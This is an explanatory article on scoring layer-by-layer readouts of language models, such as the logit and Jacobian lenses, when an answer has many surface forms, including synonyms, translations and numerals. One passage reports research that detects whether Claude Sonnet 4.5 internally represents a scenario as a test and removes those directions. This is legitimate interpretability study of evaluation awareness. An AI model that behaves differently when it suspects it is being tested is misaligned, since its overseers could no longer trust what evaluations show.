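# Scoring semantic answers in layer-by-layer readouts when the correct answer has many surface forms

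## How answers are read from a model's intermediate layers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It does this in dozens of processing steps, called layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Since 2020, researchers have been able to turn those numbers into words with little computation. They apply the model's last step, which converts numbers into a prediction, to the output of a middle layer. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and "Paris" is the top prediction at layer 20 of 32, the answer was readable twelve layers before the end.

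To make that inference, researchers must first decide what counts as the answer. This is easy for "Paris", but "shop" could also appear as "store", the plural "shops" or the French *magasin*, and a model's vocabulary may contain only fragments of longer words. Each of these is a surface form, one written way of expressing an answer, and the method detects only the forms on the researcher's list. A short list makes answers seem to appear late or never, while a very long one will produce some matches by chance.

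### From text to a score for every token

A model processes text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Common English words often have their own token, and rarer words are split into several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

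The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2). Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the text. What it adds depends on the vectors at that position and at earlier ones, never at later ones. Write $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for that layer's addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_\ell = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_\ell .$$

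Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The vector has the same length after every layer, so anything that takes the last layer's vector as input can also take an earlier layer's.

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (normalization) and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, which many papers call the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product of the vector with a token's row is a single number, the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

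$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so any probability given to "flower" is unavailable to "blossom", even though either word would do. Nothing in the output matrix marks the two words as equivalent. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Readout Prism* that near-synonyms and translations occupy different rows, so a token-by-token account can miss what they have in common.

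### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the output matrix of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the vectors from its middle layers, and found that the results made sense. The method is now known as the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The lens differs from the model's own last step only in using $h_\ell$ in place of $h_L$, which amounts to assuming that all the remaining layers add zero. Its output is a layerwise readout, a probability for every token in the vocabulary, computed from an intermediate layer. On GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later layers improved on them. For example, after the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was at first "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive".

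The lens would produce garbage on a model that made the same predictions but began every layer by rotating the vector into new coordinates. Real models mostly don't do this, and nostalgebraist offered two reasons why. Each layer only adds to the running sum, so keeping the same coordinates is the easy default. The usual training methods also penalize large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are reasons to expect rough agreement between layers, which is what we see in practice.

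Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave poor results on several model families released after GPT-2. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. When this happens, a scorer can mistake a word from the prompt for an answer the model has computed.

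The same study found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did. This bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. For scale, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. So a token can score well at a middle layer partly because the lens gives it extra probability on every prompt.

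Whichever model is used, a readout shows only that a word can be recovered from a vector. Later layers may overwrite the word or never use it. To test whether they use it, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes.

### Two fitted lenses

Belrose and colleagues proposed to repair the mismatch between layers by learning a correction for each one, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

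$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

They called this the tuned lens. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the readout at layer $\ell$ and the model's final prediction. The resulting readouts predict text much better than those of the logit lens and are much less biased towards particular tokens.

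The Jacobian lens is newer, and its fitting has a different aim. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the question of what would happen to the final vector if one nudged the vector at layer $\ell$. For small nudges the answer is a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector. A nudge at position $t$ can affect the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$, so there is one Jacobian for each such pair. The lens uses their average:

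$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

One runs the model on a text, computes the derivatives backwards from the end to layer $\ell$, and averages them over positions and then over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer, which is reused for every later prompt. The Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with the way that text uses the word, and averaging keeps mainly the general tendency. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, connects the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and works out the errors that arise when the network is far from linear.

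If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for the drift in coordinates between layers, so words become legible earlier. It also includes later positions, so it picks up words the model is disposed to produce at some point, as well as the next one. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were informative from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that range they were mostly noise, and after it they showed little but the next token.

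Because of the second addition, the Jacobian lens agrees least of the three lenses with the model's actual next-token probabilities. For scoring, this means that a value of 0.3 on "flower" measures relative strength, not a 30% chance that "flower" comes next.

### Why the tuned lens hides intermediate forms

The tuned lens is a poor tool for this job because it is trained to predict the model's output as closely as possible. Suppose a vector at a middle layer decodes most naturally to "flower", while the model's final answer is the Chinese word "花". Training then penalizes the tuned lens for showing "flower" and rewards it for showing "花". The fitted matrix will use any regularity in the vector that helps predict the final token. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) rejected the tuned lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?* because its training would "optimize away" the English words they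 were looking for. *RomanLens* (2025), a study of whether models pass through Latin-alphabet spellings on the way to other scripts, avoids it for the same reason.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses side by side. On one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and fragments such as "valea" lower down. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" was never its top prediction. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens, but almost all of that improvement came from the constant $b_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

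Results from multilingual prompts are less clear. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares the lenses on open-ended text and finds that the logit lens gives more probability to English, while the tuned lens shifts towards the language of the task. The paper suggests that the tuned lens may partly collapse intermediate evidence into the final language. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the logit lens is accurate, and the logit lens's output was hard to interpret for some of the models.

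One weakness of the Jacobian lens is that the texts used for the averaging affect the words that come out. He and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, and applied both to the same vectors. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, in the model Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave "伦敦", the Chinese name. Across four layers of that model, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for 51% to 80% of the prompts. In a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the figure was 64% to 100%, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. Accepting only one surface form is therefore too strict, since a scorer that accepts only "London" would count the English-fitted lens as finding the answer and the Chinese-fitted lens as missing it.

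### One prompt, two scorers

The mix-up between "flower" and "花" comes from an experiment by Wendler and colleagues. Their prompt to Llama-2 lists four French words with their Chinese translations: "vertu" and "德", "siège" and "座", "neige" and "雪", "montagne" and "山". It then gives a fifth French word, "fleur", and stops just before the correct translation, "花". They applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt. The final layer ranked "花" first, but intermediate layers decoded to "flower", an English word that appears nowhere in the French and Chinese prompt.

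The layer at which the answer appears in this readout depends on which words the scorer accepts. A scorer who accepts only "花" finds the answer close to the end; on average, over many such prompts, the Chinese word's probability spiked only in the last five layers. A scorer who also accepts "flower" finds the answer many layers earlier, because this lenient score measures when the meaning becomes readable rather than when the output word becomes dominant. The lenient score is therefore the relevant one for a question about meaning, whether or not the model "translates through English" in any deeper sense.

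Once "flower" counts, though, "flowers", "blossom" and German "Blume" could count too. Someone has to decide which surface forms count as the answer to a given prompt, and those forms make up its answer set. Wendler and colleagues used one word in each language, so they did not count any probability on "blossom". *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a study of the multilingual model Aya-23, includes synonyms in 13 languages.

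The next step is to choose the tokens used to detect those forms, called the token set. This is nearly trivial for "flower", but for a longer word the readout may show only an ambiguous fragment. Barez and colleagues give the example of a lens that shows "photo", which could be the start of "photoperiodism" or of some other word.

The last step is to combine the values of all these tokens into one number per layer. The Aya-23 study adds up the probabilities of the synonyms and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) instead multiplies the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens, which gives a value for the whole sequence. nostalgebraist looked at ranks, reasoning that a token in the top ten of 50,257 but not first is a near miss. The choice of rule can affect the score as much as the choice of tokens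 to count. Suppose a middle layer gives "flower" a probability of 0.40, "flowers" 0.10, "blossom" 0.05 and "花" 0.01. Adding them up yields 0.56, taking the largest yields 0.40, and counting "花" alone yields 0.01. "花" could still rank fifth in the whole vocabulary, which is a hit if the cut-off is ten but a miss if it is one.

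## Deciding which forms count as the same answer

Researchers have to write the list of accepted words before they see the readout, because writing it afterward lets them get almost any result. In the "flower" example, the same readout scored 0.56 with four accepted words and 0.01 with one. The top ten tokens at each of 32 layers give 320 chances to find a word that looks right, and someone who already knows the answer usually will.

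Gurnee and colleagues chose the accepted answers before looking at the readout in one experiment and afterwards in another. To compare lenses, they assembled prompts with a known intermediate answer that was neither in the prompt nor identical to the output, then checked whether it reached the top of the readout. To study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes a staged scenario as a test, they picked 28 tokens, such as "fake", "mock" and "simulation", from those that had already appeared in the top 20 on the same prompts. This was reasonable because they then removed the directions for those tokens from the model and measured the change in its behaviour. Using the same list to measure how often the model recognizes a test would be circular, since every token on it had already matched.

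### A substitution test

Researchers who grade question-answering systems have the same problem with whole answers. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether a second answer could replace the first for someone asking the question. The second answer had to convey at least the same relevant information and add nothing misleading or superfluous. The raters accepted 55% of the answers whose wording differed from the reference, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

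For a layerwise readout, this test should ignore the prompt's demand for a particular language or wording, because the model may represent the right meaning in the wrong language. A form counts if it would answer the prompt correctly without that demand. For the prompt that ends with "fleur", any form that gives the meaning of "fleur" counts, so "flower" and "Blume" are correct, while "petal", "rose" and "plant" are not. "Blossom" is arguable because it usually means the flower of a tree, so someone has to decide whether it counts and record the decision.

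Whether two forms count as the same answer depends on the prompt. Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" only because the question had already asked about teachers. Similarly, "shop" and "store" can both name a place to buy bread, but only "store" can mean keeping something for later. Lexical databases are therefore useful for finding candidates, but each candidate still has to be checked against the prompt.

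Some prompts require a specific word or form, so alternatives with the same meaning should not count as correct. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night" and found "fight" in the readout before the model had begun its rhyming second line. "Battle" means much the same but doesn't rhyme. Prompts that ask for a plural or a spelling also require a specific form.

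Ideally, two people apply the test without seeing any readouts. The annotation guidelines in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) are a usable model. Annotators judge meaning in the context of the question and don't require an exact match. The guidelines also tell them not to rely on their own knowledge, but that won't work for translations, because the judge has to know the language.

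Even careful judges will miss some correct forms. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found that in 90% of the examples they analysed for exact matching, the reference list lacked an answer that people considered correct. If a readout contains a valid synonym missing from the list, the researcher can add it, but should then score prompts whose readouts nobody has inspected.

### Four nested answer sets

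The substitution test gives the widest defensible set of forms. This set contains three narrower ones, and it is useful to record all four. For example, a prompt might ask for the French translation of "shop", with "magasin" as the expected answer. The probabilities below are invented values for one middle layer.

| Answer set | Forms it adds | Probability added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
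| Exact expected form | "magasin" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Spelling variants | "Magasin", "MAGASIN" | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Synonyms and inflections in the output language | "boutique", "commerce", "magasins" | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Translations | "store", "tienda", "商店" | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Each set contains the one above it, so as the set widens, the summed probability can only stay the same or rise, and the answer can only first appear at the same layer or an earlier one. The size of each increase shows why the narrowest score is low. Here nearly all the probability comes from adding the translations, so the layer represents the meaning but hardly favours French yet. If the largest increase had come from adding the spelling variants, the narrowest score would have been low only because of capital letters.

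The table omits the English word "shop" because it appears in the prompt. The word passes the substitution test, since it would be a correct answer if the prompt didn't require French. But Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, put that concept at the top of the readout on most trials in two of their three tasks. Prompt words therefore need a separate set, even when they are correct.

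Wrong answers of the same type, such as "école" (school) or "banque" (bank), also need a separate set, which can later serve as a control. So do words that are merely related, such as "customer" or "bread". *Getting More from Less* (2024), a study of multilingual training, tracked the correct answer separately from all the other possible answers. It found that after training, the wrong ones had almost no probability among the English words in the middle layers, which a single pooled score could not have shown.

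### Which set suits which claim

"The model has retrieved the answer" is a claim about meaning, so it allows the widest set of forms. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of why models fail to recall facts in some languages, used a narrower set. It counted only prompts where the top token at a middle layer matched the English answer. At one of the layers tested, 504 of 2,385 prompts passed, and in 225 of those the model's final answer was wrong. These 225 cases suggest that the model had the fact and lost it before the output. The true number could be higher or lower, because an English-only set misses any answer that the model held in another language, and the matching rule accepted some wrong answers. A token passed if it was part of the answer or contained it, so "Niger" would pass when the answer was "Nigeria".

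The claim that a model is working in English compares languages, so it needs a separate set of accepted answers for each language rather than one pool of translations. The sets also mustn't overlap, which means discarding some data. Wendler and colleagues dropped every German, French and Russian word that began with the same token as its English translation, leaving 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. They also wrote prompts with one obvious answer, because a token like "an" is common in English, French and German. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) widened each language's set from one word to all the words for a concept, so that "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count as French for "shop", and allowed no token to belong to two sets.

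Some claims about language can be tested without an answer set. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added up the probability of all English function words (words like "the") while a model went from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. The total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. This is good evidence of a lean towards English in the middle layers, but it can't show whether the model had found the right word.

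The claim that a model is about to say a particular word requires the narrowest set of forms, and the word scored should be the one the model goes on to produce, even if it's wrong. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to choose an item and keep it secret, they searched the earlier readouts for the item it later named.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) scores all the synonyms for each concept in each language and keeps the one that scores best at the final layer. This works well enough for tracing an output word back through the layers. For retrieval, it can undercount correct answers in the middle layers, because "magasin" may score higher there even when "boutique" scores higher at the final layer. Choosing the synonym by its final-layer score also biases comparisons between layers in favour of the final one.

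### Hard cases

For a Chinese prompt that asks for the opposite of "小" (small), the expected answer is "大". "Big" and "large" pass the substitution test and belong among the translations. Gurnee and colleagues also saw "bigger" in the readout. Strictly, "bigger" is the opposite of "smaller", but it can count because it's an inflection of a correct answer and the prompt doesn't depend on the difference. They also treated the two forms as a pair when they swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" inside the model, which changed the output from "大" to "长" (long). "Opposite" also appeared, but it belongs with the related words because it names the task.

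"Nine", "9" and "九" are the same number, so all three count as the same answer. Leaving one out can distort the result. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used sums in which the model had to supply the last number. The numeral and the English word had similar log probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral dominated. Accepting only "9" would miss the probability assigned to "nine" in the earlier layers.

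Two expressions can have the same value without being the same answer. Wu and colleagues found that "5+3" and "two plus six" had more similar internal vectors than expressions with different values, but "two plus six" is not an acceptable answer to 5+3. Nearby numbers are also wrong answers, such as the 39, 41 and 43 that appeared in the readout alongside "forty" when a model silently counted the 40 characters in a line.

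Each step of a numerical computation also needs its own answer set. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to work out 3² − 2 silently, the readout showed "nine" and then "seven". "Nine" is correct for the first step but wrong for the second.

"Animal" is not an acceptable answer for "cat" because it leaves out what the asker wanted to know. Li and colleagues take the same rule from trivia competitions. Under this rule, "Europe" is a wrong answer to where the Eiffel Tower is if the expected answer is "France", but it's acceptable if the question asks for a continent. It can be hard to decide whether an answer is specific enough. The quiz show *Jeopardy!* rejected "endoscope" where it expected the narrower "laparoscope", and later reversed the ruling. An answer can also be too narrow. Dumas and colleagues' German set for "cat" contains "Kater" (tomcat), which seems harmless in a translation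 exercise but would be wrong for a prompt about a cat with kittens.

"Whiskers" fails more clearly, since it isn't an animal. It may still appear, because readouts contain many associated words. After a model had read only the word "shark", Gurnee and colleagues found "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" in the readout. When the list continued with more animals, nearly all of the list's 80 words were in the readout within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached. Even "cat" can therefore appear merely because the topic is animals, so its score needs to be compared with the scores of "dog" and "horse".

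Related words can support weaker claims. Gurnee and colleagues told an automated auditor to look for a family of words instead of one exact term. This is a sensible way to find out what topics a model is processing, but it is too loose for deciding whether the model has computed a particular answer.

A word with two senses can pass the test for inclusion and still mislead, because the readout gives only its spelling. Gurnee and colleagues used "fictional" as a sign that a model represents its situation as a possible test, and noted that the word might also appear in an ordinary conversation about novels. Researchers can keep such a word in the set if they mark it as ambiguous and report the score with and without it.

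### Yes-or-no or graded membership

So far every form has been either in or out. The alternative is to give each token $v$ a weight $m(v)$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$S_\ell = \sum_v m(v)\,p_\ell(v),$$

where $p_\ell(v)$ is the token's probability at layer $\ell$. With yes-or-no membership, $m(v)$ is always 0 or 1. For graded membership, the usual source of weights is embedding similarity. An embedding is a vector that represents a word or text, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures how similar they are.

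Graded weights could give "blossom" credit without anyone having to decide whether it counts, but they can also credit wrong answers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, even when they are opposites or rival answers. *CFMatch* (2024) reports that automatic judges built on BERT, an older language model, accepted "pear" for "apple" and "queen" for "king". These are the wrong answers that are most important to exclude when scoring a readout.

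Small similarity weights also add up across the vocabulary. If the average token has a similarity of 0.2 to the answer, a noise readout that spreads its probability evenly will score 0.2. Wu and colleagues argue that absolute similarities are hard to interpret in spaces with so many dimensions, so they compare each one with the similarity to something unrelated. Dumas and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they had a model define concepts. They scored each definition by its similarity to reference definitions and, as a baseline, reported its similarity to the definitions of other concepts. Embeddings made sense for that task because nobody can list every acceptable definition of a concept.

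A score between 0 and 1 also looks more precise than it is. Bulian and colleagues make this point about word overlap, another graded measure, where an answer scoring 0.6 was not necessarily twice as correct as one scoring 0.3. Word overlap gave 0.84 to "P is not equal to NP" when the correct answer was "NP is not equal to co-NP", and zero to "Napoleon" when the correct answer was "Napoleon's".

Yes-or-no membership also has risks, because a missing synonym gets no credit and a borderline decision about a frequent word can shift the whole curve. But these errors are visible, since anyone can read the list, dispute an entry and rerun the score. That seems to me a decisive advantage for single-word answers. Embeddings are still useful for proposing candidates, as long as people then check each one with the substitution test.

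## Adding translations and other scripts

A set of accepted translations can cover two languages or 40, and the choice limits what a readout can show. The best evidence on which languages to include comes from research on a model's latent language, which is the language whose words dominate the readout of its middle layers, whatever the language of the prompt. Studies disagree about how often this language is English, partly because they counted different words.

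### English and the output language

Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 Estonian news story that described a chatbot as thinking in English and translating the conversation into Estonian only at the last moment. They treat this as a common but untested assumption, and they tested it on Llama-2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. The training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, which still amounted to 2.6 billion Chinese tokens.

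The models did three tasks. The translation task is the one with "fleur" and "花". The repetition task has the same layout but puts Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy the last word. In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence such as "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer and basketball", translated into the language being tested.

They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with a single-token English translation and found 139. They then machine-translated these words into German, French and Russian, supplying the cloze sentence as context so that words with two meanings would be translated correctly. They dropped words that share a first token with their English translation, such as "photographier" ("photograph"). For each prompt, they scored one word in the output language and one in English by adding up the probabilities of the tokens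 that could begin each word.

In the translation and cloze tasks, all three models showed the same pattern. Neither the Chinese nor the English word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. The readout became much more concentrated when the English word's probability rose. In the largest model, its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, was about 14 bits in the first 40 layers, close to the 15 bits of a uniform spread over 32,000 tokens. Between layers 41 and 70 it was one or two bits, so a handful of tokens held most of the probability.

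Chinese repetition was the exception, with Chinese rising alongside English or even faster. In the other languages, English still tended to come first, even though the model only had to copy a word. Wendler and colleagues suspect the vocabulary is the cause, because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If they are right, some of the apparent detour through English comes from how the model splits words and has little to do with meaning.

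Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space", which lies closer to English words than to others because the model saw so much English in training. They preferred this to the idea that the model translates into English and then starts again from there, because only a small part of each middle-layer vector pointed in directions that the output matrix uses. On a scale where a typical token's own vector would score 100%, the vectors scored about 20% until layer 70 of the largest model, then rose to 30% as Chinese overtook English. The logit lens can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both would put "flower" at the top.

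Because the method scores only two words per prompt, it also can't detect a third language. Wendler and colleagues did check the source language in the translation task and found that its probability was zero throughout. But if a middle layer had assigned a probability of 0.3 to a Japanese word, their plots would not have shown it. In their Estonian test, the smallest Llama-2 never completed the cloze task correctly. The English answers had slightly more than zero probability in its middle layers, and the paper suggests that accepting synonyms might have raised the success rate.

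The pattern also appears in newer models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build a language model for Southeast Asia, used a Chinese cloze task to track two 7-billion-parameter models during training. In both, English led around layer 24 throughout training, and Chinese increasingly took over in deeper layers. But the analysis again compared only Chinese and English.

### The model's other training languages

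The obvious next test is a model trained on a lot of text in another language. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied two models each for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. The first model in each pair was trained mainly on English and then further on the other language. The second was trained on both languages from the start. For Japanese, the first was Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and the second was LLM-jp-3, whose training text was 46% English and 49% Japanese.

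They used 166 concepts with one accepted word per language, and scored each whole word by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Scoring the whole word matters for Chinese and Japanese because they share many characters. "Music" is "音乐" in Chinese and "音楽" in Japanese, so scoring only the first character can't distinguish them.

When the prompt was in the model's special language, the models that had learned both languages from the start mostly used that language in their middle layers, with very little English. The models with further training used a mixture of the two, and most of them still used more English. The French results are harder to interpret because, as Zhong and colleagues note, some of their English words are also French words. Lucie-7B, which learned French and English together, sometimes gave the English words more probability than the French ones.

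Their clearest example is a French-to-Chinese prompt that ends with "préparation", where the correct answer is "准备". In Llama-2, the top token in the middle layers was "prepar", the beginning of the English word. In LLM-jp-3 it was "準備", the Japanese word, and Swallow showed both. A scorer that accepted only Chinese and English would miss the Japanese translation and detect the answer in LLM-jp-3 several layers late.

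The leading language also depended on the prompt. Japanese rose more in the earlier part of the middle layers when the source language was closer to Japanese, and more in the later part when the output language was. An earlier version of the study, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), found the same tendency in a previous LLM-jp model. Japanese was well ahead of English when the output was Chinese, but behind it when the output was French. A researcher who tested this model only with French output would probably conclude that it works mainly in English.

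*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* widened the search to 13 languages and accepted synonyms in each. It compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23, trained on a balanced mix of languages, with Llama 3.1, trained mostly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2, a Llama-2 model further trained on Chinese. In English-to-Chinese translation, English had the highest probability in Llama 3.1 until the layers near the output, and few other languages had much probability. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese had the highest probability through most of the layers. In Aya-23, several languages appeared at once between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

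The Japanese result is less certain because of the shared characters, although the word lists were designed to keep such overlaps small. The broader result comes from 54 translation tasks. Across the three models, the output language significantly affected the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages, while the input language significantly affected only seven. English still had significantly more probability than the other languages in Aya-23, so the study shows that other languages appear alongside English but doesn't show that they replace it.

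Adding languages is harder when the correct answer differs between countries. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions of this kind without naming the country, such as which mountain is the highest in "our country". They scored the answer for the United States in English and the answer for Japan in Japanese. When they asked in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answers through most of its middle layers, while the Japanese-trained models favoured the Japanese answers in much earlier layers.

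This is decent evidence of a cultural lean, but the score mixes the language of a word with its content. "McKinley" counts for America and "富士山" for Japan, but the English word "Fuji" counts for neither. A model that represented the Japanese answer in English would therefore score as if it had represented neither answer. Separating language from content requires scoring both answers in both languages.

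### English words in open-ended text

Each of these prompts has one correct answer, so its translations can be listed in advance. In ordinary text, the words aren't known until the model writes them, so the scorer has to work backwards from each one. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had each of four models write 720 sentences in response to open-ended prompts. For every word a model wrote in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, they checked whether an English equivalent had appeared in the readout of that model's layers.

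Schut and colleagues first tried translation software, which often gave only one translation per word, and then WordNet, a lexical database that has no prepositions or pronouns. They settled on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a judge. It received the word in context and a list of the English words decoded from the layers, picked the closest and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). They counted a grade of 4 (a close synonym) or higher as a match and ignored differences in tense. They checked 100 of the judgments by hand.

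Whether a word appeared in English first depended on its part of speech. Nouns and verbs often did, but in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, prepositions and words like "the" rarely did. When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not pass through English. A test that uses only or almost only nouns, as most word-translation tests do, will therefore overstate how much of a model's ordinary text passes through English.

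The share of words with an English match also varied widely between models. In Mandarin, it was 41% for Aya-23, 55% for Llama-3.1, 69% for Mixtral and 71% for Gemma-2. The two models trained on the fewest languages had the highest shares, which fits the idea that multilingual training weakens the English stage. However, Schut and colleagues note that training languages don't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama-3.1 in French and German, which both models handle well.

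The absolute percentages are less certain than the ranking because the judge's rules were generous. Under these rules, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" (on which), and "turned" counts as an exact translation of "bleek" because it could be the start of "turned out". "Vessel" does not count as a match for "vaas" (vase). Each decision is defensible, but the judge picks the best match from a list that often has more than ten words, so a loose rule has many chances to produce a match. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as the Dutch "water", also count as matches, although the paper shows their share separately.

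A more basic limit is that the judge looked only for English. For Aya-23, 41% of the words matched in English, but the other 59% could have appeared in Japanese, only in Mandarin, or in no readable form. The words that did match may also have been equally readable in another language. The method measures how often English appears, which is not enough to show that a model works in English rather than in several languages.

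### A match in any of 36 languages

For some questions, it doesn't matter which language the answer appears in. A model that fails to translate a Spanish word into Marathi may have misunderstood the Spanish word, or understood it but failed to find the Marathi one. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these failures by accepting a correct intermediate answer in almost any language.

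They chose 400 English words, 100 each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect translations and synonyms in 35 other languages. Then they asked Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, to translate the words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into each of 36 languages, which gives 108 language pairs. The instruction was always in English and asked for a single word.

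Because many of the words take several tokens, they decoded the middle layers step by step:

1. Run the model on the prompt and take the top token at the layer of interest.
2. Add the token that the final layer prefers to the prompt, as in normal text generation.
3. Take the top token at the layer of interest again, and repeat until the word is complete.
4. Join the tokens from that layer and compare the result with the word lists.

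An output counted as correct if it exactly matched a listed word for the concept in any language except the source language. This exclusion prevents a word copied from the prompt from counting as a match in the source language, though a word spelled the same in Spanish and English could still count as a match in English. The matches came from many languages. When the task was to translate Spanish words into Uzbek, one layer gave the Vietnamese "chậm" for "lento" (slow), and the readout for "piso" (floor) was in Persian.

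This kind of decoding can also produce words that mix languages. One intermediate output on the way from Hindi to Turkish was "동물lar", the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. The paper lists it as an example of the right concept, but exact matching against a list of Korean words would reject it. Presumably the ending appeared because the model had already begun to write in Turkish by the second step.

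To divide up the failures, Bafna and colleagues compared two accuracies. Let $I$ be the share of words with a correct answer at some layer before the last, in any accepted language. Let $F$ be the share that the model finally translated correctly into the language requested. The share of failures that count as failures of translation is then

$$\frac{I-F}{1-F}.$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 words had a correct intermediate answer and 40 had a correct final one. Of the 60 failures, 40 (67%) count as failures of translation and the other 20 as failures to work out the meaning at all. This assumes that every word with a correct final answer also had a correct intermediate one. That is nearly true, since more than 91% of the correct final answers had already appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the one requested.

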